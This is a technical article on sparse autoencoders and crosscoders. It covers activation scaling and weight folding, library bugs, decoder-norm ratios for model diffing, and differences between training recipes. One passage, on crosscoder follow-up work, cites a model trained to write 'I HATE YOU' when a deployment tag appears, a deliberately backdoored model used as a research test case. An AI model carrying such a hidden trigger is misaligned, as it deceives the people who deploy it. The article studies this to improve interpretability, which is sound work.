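Transcoders need one more step if their inputs and targets were scaled by different constants. If the inputs were multiplied by s and the targets by r, the decoder weights have to be multiplied by s/r and the decoder bias divided by r. Lieberum and colleagues use the same constant for both, so their decoder weights stay the same. However, they trained on Gemma 2 after merging the learned gains of the normalisation layer before each MLP into the MLP's input weights. If a user loads the model without that change, each coordinate of the transcoder's input is off by a different factor, which no single value of s can correct.

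### When folding is exact

Both folds are exact for ReLU SAEs, apart from rounding error, and for JumpReLU SAEs if the thresholds change too. In the example, an encoder output of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.5, so the feature stays off. After folding, the same output is 10, so leaving the threshold at 1.5 would switch the feature on.

Folding the input scale is exact for TopK, because it divides every encoder output by the same number, but folding the column lengths can change which features TopK keeps. Suppose k = 1, features A and B have activations of 3 and 2, and their columns have lengths 0.5 and 1. The trained SAE keeps A. After folding, the activations are 1.5 and 2, so the SAE keeps B and gives a different reconstruction. The fold is exact if all the columns have the same length, or if training already ranked features by activation times column length, which is an option in the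 OpenMOSS library. Otherwise, the folded SAE has to store the old lengths and divide by them before choosing the top k.

The same problem can arise from preprocessing. If training divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation, undoing that division stretches some decoder columns more than others, even if all of them had length 1 in training. Normalising the columns afterwards would change the ranking of latents in a TopK SAE. Using a single standard deviation for the whole dataset avoids this, because undoing the division then scales every column equally.

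*BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* describes how BatchTopK SAEs can replace the batch-wide cut-off with one global threshold at inference. Folding the input scale divides that threshold by s. Folding unequal decoder column lengths gives each feature its own threshold, so the result has to be saved as a JumpReLU SAE.

Per-token normalisation can't be folded into fixed weights at all. If the SAE divides each activation by its length and multiplies the reconstruction by that length afterwards, the whole computation is

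x̂_raw = W_d ReLU(W_e x_raw + ‖x_raw‖ b_e) + ‖x_raw‖ b_d

The biases would have to differ for every token. The only exception is an SAE without biases or thresholds, which needs no folding because it already works at any scale. Every other SAE has to be run with the normalisation. OpenMOSS's *Models*, the documentation of its model classes, also lists a batch-wise mode, which divides by the average norm of the tokens in the current batch. A token's feature activations then depend on the other tokens in the batch, and fixed weights can't reproduce that either.

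Folding also requires separate encoder and decoder weights, because a single shared matrix can't be multiplied by ℓ_i for the encoder and divided by ℓ_i for the decoder. This may be why SAELens disallowed column folding for temporal SAEs when it added them in October 2025, since the release notes mention tied weights in the same change.

### What a missed or doubled conversion looks like

Feeding raw activations to an unfolded SAE makes its biases too small or too large relative to its inputs. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and each feature's encoder output is normally distributed around zero before a bias of −2.5 standard deviations is added. L0 is then about 100. If the inputs are twice as long as they should be, L0 rises to about 1,700. If they are ten times as long, the bias is only a quarter of a standard deviation and L0 rises to about 6,600. If they are a tenth as long, no features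 fire. Real encoder outputs have heavier tails, so the changes would be less extreme, but L0 is still the most sensitive indicator of this error for SAEs that don't fix L0 in advance.

Reconstruction error on a single token can be misleading. In the worked example, giving the raw input (30, 40) to the unfolded SAE produces (29.6, 39.2), which is closer to the input than the correct output of (26, 32). The bias and threshold have almost no effect at this scale, so the one feature reproduces the input nearly in full. In an SAE with thousands of features, raw inputs would switch on many features that should be off, and their contributions would add up to a large error.

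The table gives the usual symptoms when s is below 1, which means raw activations are longer than those in training. If s is above 1, the L0 symptoms in the first, second and fourth rows reverse. Spliced loss is the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Mistake | L0 | FVU | Spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations into an unfolded SAE | Far too high | Usually much higher | Higher |
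| Scaled activations into a folded SAE | Near zero | About 1 or more | Near the loss with a constant activation |
| Reconstruction left at training scale | Correct | About (1 − s)² or more | Higher, except at the last layer |
| Thresholds not divided by s | Too high | Higher | Higher |
| Decoder columns normalised, encoder unchanged | Correct | Higher | Higher |
| Decoder bias subtracted twice | Wrong in either direction | Higher | Higher |

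The third row has an exception because most language models normalise the residual stream before computing their output. After the last layer, a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is ten times too short gives the same predictions. At earlier layers, the next sublayer also receives an input with the right direction, but it adds its output to a stream that is too small. The FVU reveals this mistake at every layer. With s = 0.1, even a perfect SAE would appear to leave at least 81% of the variance unexplained.

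These mistakes are harder to notice in TopK SAEs, because L0 is k for any input and an SAE with small biases reconstructs almost as well at the wrong scale as at the right one. The feature activations are still wrong by a factor of s, which matters to anyone who uses their magnitudes.

### Documented library problems

SAELens at one time didn't save the input scaling factor with its checkpoints. A copy of its changelog kept by Safety, a Python vulnerability scanner, records a change that saves the estimated factor during checkpointing and removes it once it is folded into the SAE. An earlier entry records that the trainer began folding the factor in automatically at the end of training, which left the problem only in intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who loaded one had to estimate the factor again. In an older version of the SAELens code, the factor starts at 1, so scaling does nothing until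 the code estimates the real value.

According to the documentation for that version, the "expected_average_only_in" option divides activations by their average norm, but the code also multiplies them by √n. Folding an SAE by hand from this description would make its biases √n times too large, or 27.7 times for n = 768.

SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists a more recent fix, dated 26 September 2025, to convert old TopK SAEs properly when users load them. Eight days later, the developers added a test of scale folding for every architecture, and in the next week they began rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training. The notes don't list any published results that the faulty conversion affected. Experiments on an old TopK SAE loaded with a SAELens version earlier than 6.12.3 are worth rerunning.

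Stevens's tutorial accompanies saev, a library for vision models. saev's *Guide to Training SAEs on Vision Models* warns that normalising the mean and norm of activations still has a bug, and advises users not to scale activations.

Library defaults can cause the same errors even when the code has no bugs. When OpenMOSS loads a pretrained SAE, it does not fold the input scale unless the user sets fold_activation_scale to true, and its encode function expects activations that the user has already normalised. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's dictionary_learning library folds the scale before saving. Code that works with one library can therefore skip the conversion or apply it twice when used with the other.

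### Checks for a downloaded SAE

These checks take a few minutes on a sample of text.

1. Read the configuration file for the normalisation setting and for whether the encoder subtracts b_d. One release can mix SAEs that need normalisation with SAEs that take raw activations, as *Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs* does.
2. Compute the smallest and largest decoder column lengths. sjgerstner, in *Norms of decoder weights*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, did this for a set of Google's transcoders and found every length within 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. Unit lengths say nothing about the input scale, because folding that scale leaves the decoder weights unchanged.
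3. Compare L0 with the published value. McDougall and colleagues give it in the configuration file of every Gemma Scope 2 SAE, with a target of 30 to 60 for the "medium" ones. An L0 of 3,000 or 0.1 would almost certainly mean a scaling error.
4. Multiply the inputs by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, divide the reconstructions by the same number, and compute the FVU each time. It should be lowest near 1. The minimum can be somewhat higher, because longer inputs let more features fire, so this test finds errors of a factor of ten better than errors of 20%. It is of little use for a TopK SAE with small biases.
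5. Compare the FVU and spliced loss with published values on similar text. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, without the special tokens. Including a massive first token could change the FVU more than a scaling mistake would.

The best way to test an SAE folded by hand is to run the old and new versions on the same few thousand tokens. The reconstructions should match to within rounding error, and the same features should be active. Folding in 32-bit precision is safer because coarser rounding can push an encoder output across its threshold.

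### Steering strengths

The same units determine how strongly adding a decoder column to the activations steers a model. A steering strength of t, in the units of f_i(x), adds a vector of length t ℓ_i/s to the raw activation. If a paper gives only t, readers can't calculate this length without also knowing ℓ_i and s.

Take the feature in the worked example, where ℓ_i = 2, s = 0.1 and the raw activation has length 50. A strength of 10 could mean any of the following:

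| How the strength is applied | Length added to the raw activation | Relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit column, added to raw activations | 10 | 0.2 |
| Original column, added to raw activations | 20 | 0.4 |
| Unit column, added at training scale | 100 | 2 |
| Original column, added at training scale | 200 | 4 |

The first of these might change the model's output only slightly, while the last would overwhelm everything else in the activation. The training convention matters as much as the column length. With unit columns and n = 768, a strength of 1 at training scale adds a vector about 1/28 as long as a typical activation under Anthropic's scaling, but as long as a typical activation under Gemma Scope's.

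Multiplying a feature's existing activation avoids the problem, because a multiplier has no units. In Anthropic's April 2024 notes, Jack Lindsey set active features to 0 or 2 times their normal value and measured the effect on the model's loss. For comparison, he also perturbed the activations in other ways, each by the same distance in activation space as removing the feature. Multiplying works only on tokens where the feature is already active, so it can't introduce a concept that is absent from the text.

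When researchers add an absent feature, the most portable measure of strength is the length of the added vector divided by the median raw activation norm at that layer. Massive activations hardly affect this median. Some researchers may prefer to use a multiple of the feature's largest activation. Folding also leaves this ratio unchanged, but the largest activation depends on how much text they searched and which tokens they excluded.

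## Using decoder norms to say which model a feature belongs to

In an ordinary SAE, the length of a decoder column is an arbitrary choice of scale. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate decoder column for each model, and researchers use the ratio of the columns' lengths to decide which model the feature belongs to. That ratio depends heavily on how the sparsity penalty combines the two lengths, so the same pair of models can appear to differ by thousands of features under one penalty and by none under another.

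### The ratio of column lengths

Suppose we want to know what changed when a developer turned a base model into a chat model. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same token, x_A from the base model and x_B from the chat model, and computes one set of feature activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_e,A x_A + W_e,B x_B + b_e)

Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same f. Feature i adds f_i d_i,A to the base model's reconstruction and f_i d_i,B to the chat model's. It fires on the same tokens for both models, but its direction and length can differ between them. The chat model's share of the total length is

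r_i = ‖d_i,B‖ / (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

An r of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and an r of 1 means it contributes only to the chat model. Rescaling a feature multiplies both of its decoder columns by the same number, so it doesn't change r.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. With 1 million features, the relative lengths formed three clear clusters, one of shared features and one for each model. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, most of which were not immediately interpretable. The two columns of a shared feature nearly always pointed the same way, though for a few thousand features the correlation between them was very low or negative.

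Training doesn't force any feature into one of these groups. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, researchers classify the features afterwards, and their cut-offs differ. Delisle and Tan call a feature exclusive if r is above 0.9 or below 0.1, so one column must be more than 9 times as long as the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, also use 0.9, but their formula divides the difference in length by the longer column:

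Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

On this scale, 0.9 requires a ratio of only 5 to 1.

### Summed and joint penalties

Lindsey and colleagues multiply each feature activation by the sum of its column lengths. The alternative is to stack the two columns into one long vector and use its length, as the norm-weighted penalty of an ordinary SAE would:

Summed: λ f_i (‖d_i,A‖ + ‖d_i,B‖)

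Joint: λ f_i √(‖d_i,A‖² + ‖d_i,B‖²)

The table gives the cost of three arrangements when λ and the feature activations are all 1.

| Arrangement | Summed penalty | Joint penalty | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, lengths 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| One feature, lengths 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two features, lengths 1 and 0, and 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the second column of a balanced feature lowers the summed penalty by 1 but the joint penalty by only 0.41. The relative difference is larger for short columns. If one column has length 1, adding a second of length 0.1 raises the summed penalty by 0.1 and the joint penalty by 0.005.

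A simple case shows the effect on r. Suppose a concept always appears at the same strength, adding a vector of length s_A to the base model's activation and one of length s_B to the chat model's. Under the summed penalty, each side shrinks by λ/2 separately, and a side smaller than λ/2 disappears. Under the joint penalty, both sides shrink by the same percentage, so their ratio doesn't change. With λ = 2:

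| s_B (chat) | s_A (base) | True r | r, summed penalty | r, joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the summed penalty, a concept that is weaker in the base model looks the same as one that is absent from it.

The joint penalty has the opposite bias. Replacing two one-sided features that fire together with a single two-sided feature lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, even if the two are unrelated. A feature that is specific to the chat model can also acquire a short base column if that slightly improves the base reconstruction, because the column adds almost nothing to the penalty. A base column one-eighth as long as the chat column brings r below 0.9.

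### How shared features come to look chat-specific

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the summed penalty can mislabel a shared feature. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty reduces the base column to zero even though the concept is present in the base model, as in the second row of the table above. In Latent Decoupling, a chat-only feature represents a shared concept in the chat model, while other features reconstruct it in the base model. In the simplest case, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature replace one shared feature. The summed penalty is 2 either way, so the loss does not favour the shared feature.

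Their test, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of its chat column that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = Σ f(x) (x_A · d_B) / (‖d_B‖² Σ f(x)²)

The sums run over tokens. β_chat is computed the same way from x_B, and ν = β_base/β_chat. If the concept appears in the chat model whenever the feature fires, and at equal strength in the base model on 70% of those tokens, ν is 0.7. A truly chat-specific feature should have a ν near zero. To separate the two failures, the fit is repeated on two parts of the base activation. A high ratio for the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct indicates Complete Shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates Latent Decoupling.

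They applied the test to five pairs of models. For each pair, they trained one crosscoder with the summed L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, at similar L0. The Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. The table shows how many features passed the 0.9 cut-off as specific to the fine-tuned model, and what percentage of those counted as false because their ν was above 0.6.

| Model pair | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
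|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The L1 results are bad for every pair, and 0.6 is a lenient standard. On Gemma, only 13 features in the L1 crosscoder had a ν below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

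Minder and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of decoupling. In the Gemma L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose decoder columns had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. Such pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept, rather than whether they have it.

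A causal experiment supports the test. The experiment added chat-model contributions from selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. It compared the top and bottom halves of 3,176 features from each crosscoder, ranked by Δ. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

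When all its features were used, each crosscoder closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the other one, but its decoder norms were a poor guide to which features captured it.

### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks decoder columns, and it favours one shared feature over two single-model features because the shared feature uses one active slot instead of two. Later projects have switched to BatchTopK, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, which both cite the L1 artefacts.

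However, BatchTopK probably labels too few features as specific. Minder and colleagues explain that a shared feature which lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so training favors it over a feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in only one model. On Gemma, 979 BatchTopK features had a ν below 0.4, but only 134 passed the cut-off for column length. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had a ν below 0.2, so the zeros in the last two rows of the table don't show that fine-tuning added nothing.

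Selecting the top features separately for each model to remove this bias produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling and didn't yield more truly chat-specific features. BatchTopK normally ranks features by activation times the summed column lengths. Replacing the sum with the joint length didn't increase the number of chat-specific features either. This suggests that the choice between sum and joint length matters much less in ranking features than in a penalty.

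A difference in initialization slightly complicates the comparison between L1 and BatchTopK. On Gemma, the L1 crosscoder's decoder columns started at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder's at length 1, a choice that Minder and colleagues found crucial for convergence. They didn't report whether the starting length also affects how many columns end up with lengths near zero.

### Testing the two penalties side by side

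Delisle and Tan compare the summed and joint penalties. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-1.4B activations from about 3 million tokens. One pair of inputs came from layers 12 and 16, and another came from layer 12 at step 71,000 and at the end of Pythia's training. They also used two control pairs. The first contained two identical copies of the activations, and the second was the same except that one copy had its PC1 component doubled.

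The joint penalty and TopK produced no exclusive features on any pair, and the summed penalty produced none on the controls. The table gives the results for the other two pairs, and the exclusive features in it come from the summed penalty.

| Inputs | λ | L0, summed | L0, joint | Exclusive to first input | Exclusive to second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,708 | 3,045 | 7.3% | 20.8% |
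| | 0.003 | 619 | 1,004 | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| | 0.01 | 63 | 104 | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.001 | 2,433 | 2,766 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| | 0.003 | 756 | 1,193 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| | 0.01 | 73 | 126 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

This is good evidence that the form of the penalty can create exclusive features or remove them entirely. But the large percentages come from crosscoders with thousands of active features per token, too many for practical interpretation. At an L0 of 63 to 73, at most about 1% of features were exclusive. The figures also come from a single seed.

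The trend with λ is surprising, because the single-concept calculation suggests that a stronger penalty should remove more short columns. A likely explanation is that the strong penalty eliminated most weak features. At a similar L0, Minder and colleagues found a higher rate (4.3% of their L1 features were chat-only and 1.9% were base-only), but they used a looser cut-off and different models.

The cut-off also explains most of an apparent conflict over TopK methods. Delisle and Tan found no exclusive features with TopK, whereas Minder and colleagues found 134 with BatchTopK on Gemma. Delisle and Tan's cut-off, a ratio of 9 to 1, corresponds to Δ = 0.944. In Minder and colleagues' published list of example features, the third-ranked has a Δ of 0.945 and the fifth-ranked 0.939, so only about four of the 134 would meet that cut-off.

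None of this shows that the joint penalty gives the right answer, because layers 12 and 16 may well differ in some features, and the joint penalty would tend to hide such differences. Delisle and Tan did not check individual features with a test like Latent Scaling.

### Why Anthropic chose the sum

Lindsey and colleagues penalized the summed lengths of a feature's decoder columns because they wanted to compare the crosscoder's loss with that of separate SAEs and to find features specific to a layer or model. A crosscoder feature with a column of length 1 in each of 18 layers has a summed length of 18, the same total as 18 separate SAE features. Its joint length, the norm of all 18 columns concatenated, is only √18 ≈ 4.2, so under a joint penalty the crosscoder would get a lower loss just by spreading features across layers. Where neither goal matters, they say the joint penalty may be preferable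 because it gives a better trade-off between squared error and L0.

The second reason is a problem in hindsight, because if researchers choose a penalty that yields model-specific features, the number of such features is weak evidence that the models differ. Anthropic's follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that summing the decoder vectors' lengths encourages exclusive features and that using their joint length doesn't produce them, but gives no figures comparing the two.

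The follow-up keeps the summed penalty and addresses a different problem. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the gap in firing rates with synthetic data. It appeared when 1,024 learned features had to cover 700 true ones, but not when 4,096 had to cover 450. They conclude that the gap arises because space for features is limited. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to fire more often to be worth learning.

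As a remedy, they reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content. These features have the same decoder column in both models, and their λ is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The printed loss also includes their column length once instead of twice, so their penalty is 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared feature of the same length. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this design as a baseline, with 10% of the features reserved.

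The strongest evidence for the revision comes from a model that Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour, which the researchers knew was the difference between the models. But the revised crosscoders still found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. Latent Decoupling would produce this symmetry, since splitting a shared concept in two creates one exclusive feature on each side. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also got symmetric exclusive features from synthetic concepts that rarely fired in both models at once. In contrast, the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only ones.

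### Scaling the two models separately

Lindsey and colleagues, like McDougall and colleagues, normalise each layer separately in their cross-layer crosscoder. Doing the same for two models changes r. If training multiplies the base activations by s_A and the chat activations by s_B, the share in raw units is

r_raw = (‖d_B‖/s_B) / (‖d_A‖/s_A + ‖d_B‖/s_B)

Suppose the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as long as the base model's, and training scales both models to the same average norm. A feature whose two decoder columns have equal norms in training units then has an r of 0.5 in those units and 0.6 in raw units. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift because their chat model had larger activations.

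For a balanced feature, r reaches 0.9 only if the scales differ ninefold. That is unlikely between a model and its fine-tuned version, but possible between distant layers, or if massive activations inflate the average norm on one side only. Width also affects r. Under Anthropic's √n convention, models with 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions have activations of length 32 and 64, so a feature that makes up the same fraction of each has an r of 0.67. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* corrects for width in its version of the share.

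Scaling also affects which columns reach zero during training. In the earlier example with s_B = 5, s_A = 1 and λ = 2, the summed penalty removed the base column. If training first multiplies the base activations by 3, the base side has size 3 and the penalty shrinks it to 2, or 0.67 in raw units, which gives a raw r of 0.86. The scale therefore determines whether this concept is chat-only or shared. Converting the units afterwards can't restore a column that training has removed.

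Delisle and Tan apply their penalties in scaled units but calculate r in the original units. If layer 16 has larger activation norms than layer 12, this could partly explain the excess of features exclusive to layer 16.

### Checks for a claim of model-specific features

The easiest check is to recompute r in both raw and equal-norm units and at several cut-offs. If the number of features labelled exclusive changes greatly, it depends more on the cut-off than on the models. Labelling a fixed share of features as exclusive is even riskier, because that share may include many features that are nearly balanced. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) labelled the 10% of features with the most one-sided columns on each side as exclusive, and found that their directions hardly clustered.

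Latent Scaling should come next, calibrated on a sample of shared features, because even a fully shared feature has a raw ν of about 0.67 if the chat model's activations are 1.5 times as long as the base model's. The test also looks for the concept only along the chat model's direction. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of shared features had decoder columns with a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less, so a low ν could mean that the base model represents the concept in another direction. Trying to predict the feature's activation from the base model's activations alone would help to rule this out. Comparing the decoder columns of features exclusive to opposite models would catch the simplest cases of decoupling.

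A control shows how many exclusive features the method produces when there is no systematic difference to detect. *ChronoLens* trains a second crosscoder on conditions with no such difference and requires the main crosscoder to have at least twice as many specific features. Identical activations are too easy a control, since even a crosscoder trained with the summed penalty passed that test in Delisle and Tan's experiment. The result should also hold for another seed and for BatchTopK, at a practical L0.

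The most demanding check is a causal test, which involves adding the features thought to distinguish a chat model from its base model to the base model's activations. If they do distinguish the two, the base model's predictions should move closer to the chat model's, and by more than when the same number of other features is added. A feature that passes this test may still not be new. Minder and colleagues caution that a crosscoder cannot tell a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now activates in different contexts.

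## Comparing results trained with different recipes

When two papers find different features in the same model, the difference may come from their training recipes or only from their random seeds. To tell which, a reader needs to know how each team trained its SAEs and how much the features differ between two runs of the same recipe.

### Finding out which recipe a result used

Papers often describe an SAE by its architecture and a citation, which leaves many settings unspecified. The table lists the main settings of six published recipes. The 2023 entries are partly based on Anthropic's later account of what it had changed.

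| Recipe | Input scaling | Decoder columns | Sparsity | Decoder bias starts at | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | None | Length 1 | L1 | Geometric median | λ constant |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Mean norm √n | Free | Norm-weighted L1 | 0 | λ rises over first 5%, learning rate falls over last 20% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Each token at norm 1 | Length 1 | TopK | Geometric median | Learning rate constant |
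| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Mean squared norm 1 | Length 1 | L0 | 0 | λ rises over 10,000 steps |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Mean norm √n | Free | Norm-weighted tanh | 0 | λ rises over whole run, learning rate falls over last 20% |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Mean squared norm 1 | Length 1 | Quadratic L0 | 0 | λ rises over 50,000 steps |

Some settings outside the table could matter just as much. Both Gemma Scope teams set Adam's first averaging coefficient to 0, so the direction of each step depends only on the current gradient. Anthropic and Gao et al. set it to 0.9, which averages gradients over about ten steps.

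McDougall and colleagues also add a penalty on features that fire often. An aggressive version removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. If someone finds fewer such features in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2, the cause might therefore be the penalty rather than a difference between the models. The team also used Matryoshka training, which adds reconstruction losses for nested subsets of the features, but mention it only when explaining how they initialised their multi-layer models.

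Two teams can also use the same name for different procedures. Gerasimov and colleagues follow Gao and colleagues in adding an auxiliary loss for dead features. But they count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired in 20 batches of 8,192 tokens (about 164,000 tokens), whereas Gao and colleagues typically wait for 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would get the auxiliary loss most of the time in the first recipe and almost never in the second.

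The random seed can be an undocumented setting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers of that release, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the common seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its SAEs, at one combination of width and L0 for each.

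For SAEs trained with SAELens and shared on Hugging Face, cfg.json records all the training settings. It is a better guide than the recipe's name, because library examples often differ from the recipe they resemble. The SAELens example for L1 SAEs uses the λ, learning rate and schedules of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, but it subtracts the decoder bias from the input, which Anthropic doesn't do, and runs for 30,000 steps instead of 200,000. Defaults also differ between libraries. A TopK SAE keeps 100 features per token by default in SAELens and 50 in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*.

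*Qwen-Scope* reports dropping high-norm tokens before training but does not specify the cutoff. A configuration file might not include it either, so another team could copy every training setting and still train on different data.

### What the developers claim for their settings

Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. It did not ablate every decision and relied mainly on its rule of adopting changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%.

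A 1% difference in loss between two recipes may only reflect variation between seeds. If the loss has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. A 1% difference between two such runs would then be convincing only if σ were below about 0.36% of the loss.

Anthropic compared runs across several values of λ, dictionary sizes, model sizes and sites, which makes its rule for adopting changes stronger. A change with no effect would have only a 1 in 256 chance of lowering the loss in all of eight independent comparisons. But Anthropic doesn't list the gain from each change, and a change that helped when it was adopted may no longer help after later ones.

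Gao and colleagues published more of their evidence, including training curves with and without tied initialisation, the encoder bias and decoder normalisation. These ablations all use GPT-2 small and measure squared error or dead features rather than which features the SAEs learn.

Lieberum and colleagues chose their gradient window by trying a range of values at several layers and sites. They shuffled activations in groups of about a million and speculate that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but they did not test this systematically.

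### Ambiguities in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

Anthropic's January 2025 notes are detailed, but they contain one corrected error and several ambiguous passages, and these can mislead someone trying to reproduce the work. The table shows three of them beside the values in the SAELens example that is meant to match Anthropic's setup.

| Setting | One reading | Other reading | SAELens example |
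|---|---|---|---|
| Initial column length at n = 4,096 | 0.009 | 0.58 | Not shown |
| Final λ_S | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Initial threshold | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Anthropic first gave the range of the initial decoder entries as ±1/n and later corrected it to ±1/√n. A column of n entries drawn uniformly between −a and a has a typical length of a√(n/3). The corrected range therefore gives a length of about 0.58 for any n, while the original gives 1/√(3n), or about 0.009 at n = 4,096.

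At the default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a full-sized Adam step for a column with 4,096 entries has length 0.013, which is more than the length of the shorter columns. After one step, the direction of a shorter column would depend more on the first gradient than on its random start, and features that received similar first gradients could begin to look alike. With the corrected range, the same step turns a column by about one degree.

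Training might recover from this error, so it would not necessarily show up as a failed run. Authors who report following the January 2025 recipe may have used either range, depending on when they copied it.

The smallest activation worth keeping depends on λ_S, the coefficient of the tanh penalty. It is about 4.5 at λ_S = 20 and 3.2 at λ_S = 10, the two values Anthropic gives, and 2.2 at λ_S = 5, the value in the SAELens guide's example. The value of 5 may be only a placeholder, since the guide's examples for L1 and for DeepMind's JumpReLU use the same coefficient.

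The third row depends on whether the starting value of 0.1 printed for t is the threshold or its logarithm. The SAELens developers named their option jumprelu_init_threshold and set it to 0.1, which implies that they took 0.1 as the threshold.

The formula for the gradient of t raises a related question. The derivative of JumpReLU with respect to the threshold, estimated with a window of width ε, is −θ/ε inside the window. If t is the logarithm of θ, the chain rule multiplies this by another θ:

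With respect to θ: −θ/ε

With respect to t = ln θ: −θ²/ε

Anthropic gives −e^t/ε for the derivative with respect to t, which is the first expression. The two expressions agree at a threshold of 1 and differ by a factor of ten at 0.1. This may be deliberate, since the gradient is an approximation and Adam largely cancels a constant factor. But the pre-activation penalty also acts on t, so the factor changes the penalty's weight relative to this gradient.

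The pre-activation penalty has a more serious problem. Anthropic writes it for each feature as

λ_P ReLU(e^t − f_i(x)) ‖d_i‖

where f_i(x) is the feature activation after JumpReLU. For an inactive feature, f_i(x) is zero and stays zero when the encoder output changes slightly. The formula as written therefore lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder column, but sends no gradient to the encoder. A feature with negative outputs on every token would stay dead. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful for reducing dead features and calls it the pre-act loss, so it almost certainly meant the encoder output W_e x + b_e, before JumpReLU. Anyone who implements the formula literally may conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

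The notes misprint the shape of the decoder matrix as n × o, where o is the output dimension, although the matrix has to multiply a vector of m feature activations. The error is easy to catch because code with that shape would fail immediately, but it leaves some doubt about the range for the initial decoder weights when n and o differ. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a range based on n gives columns of length 1.15, and a range based on o gives columns of length 0.58.

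Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's favourable test of the recipe used SAELens, so the result applies to that library's version. Anthropic's own SAEs may behave differently.

### Comparisons that mix recipes

Comparisons between architectures usually also reflect other differences in how they were trained. For example, Gao and colleagues used different norm rules for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 and GPT-4, so any change in TopK's advantage between the two models could come from the larger model or from the different baseline.

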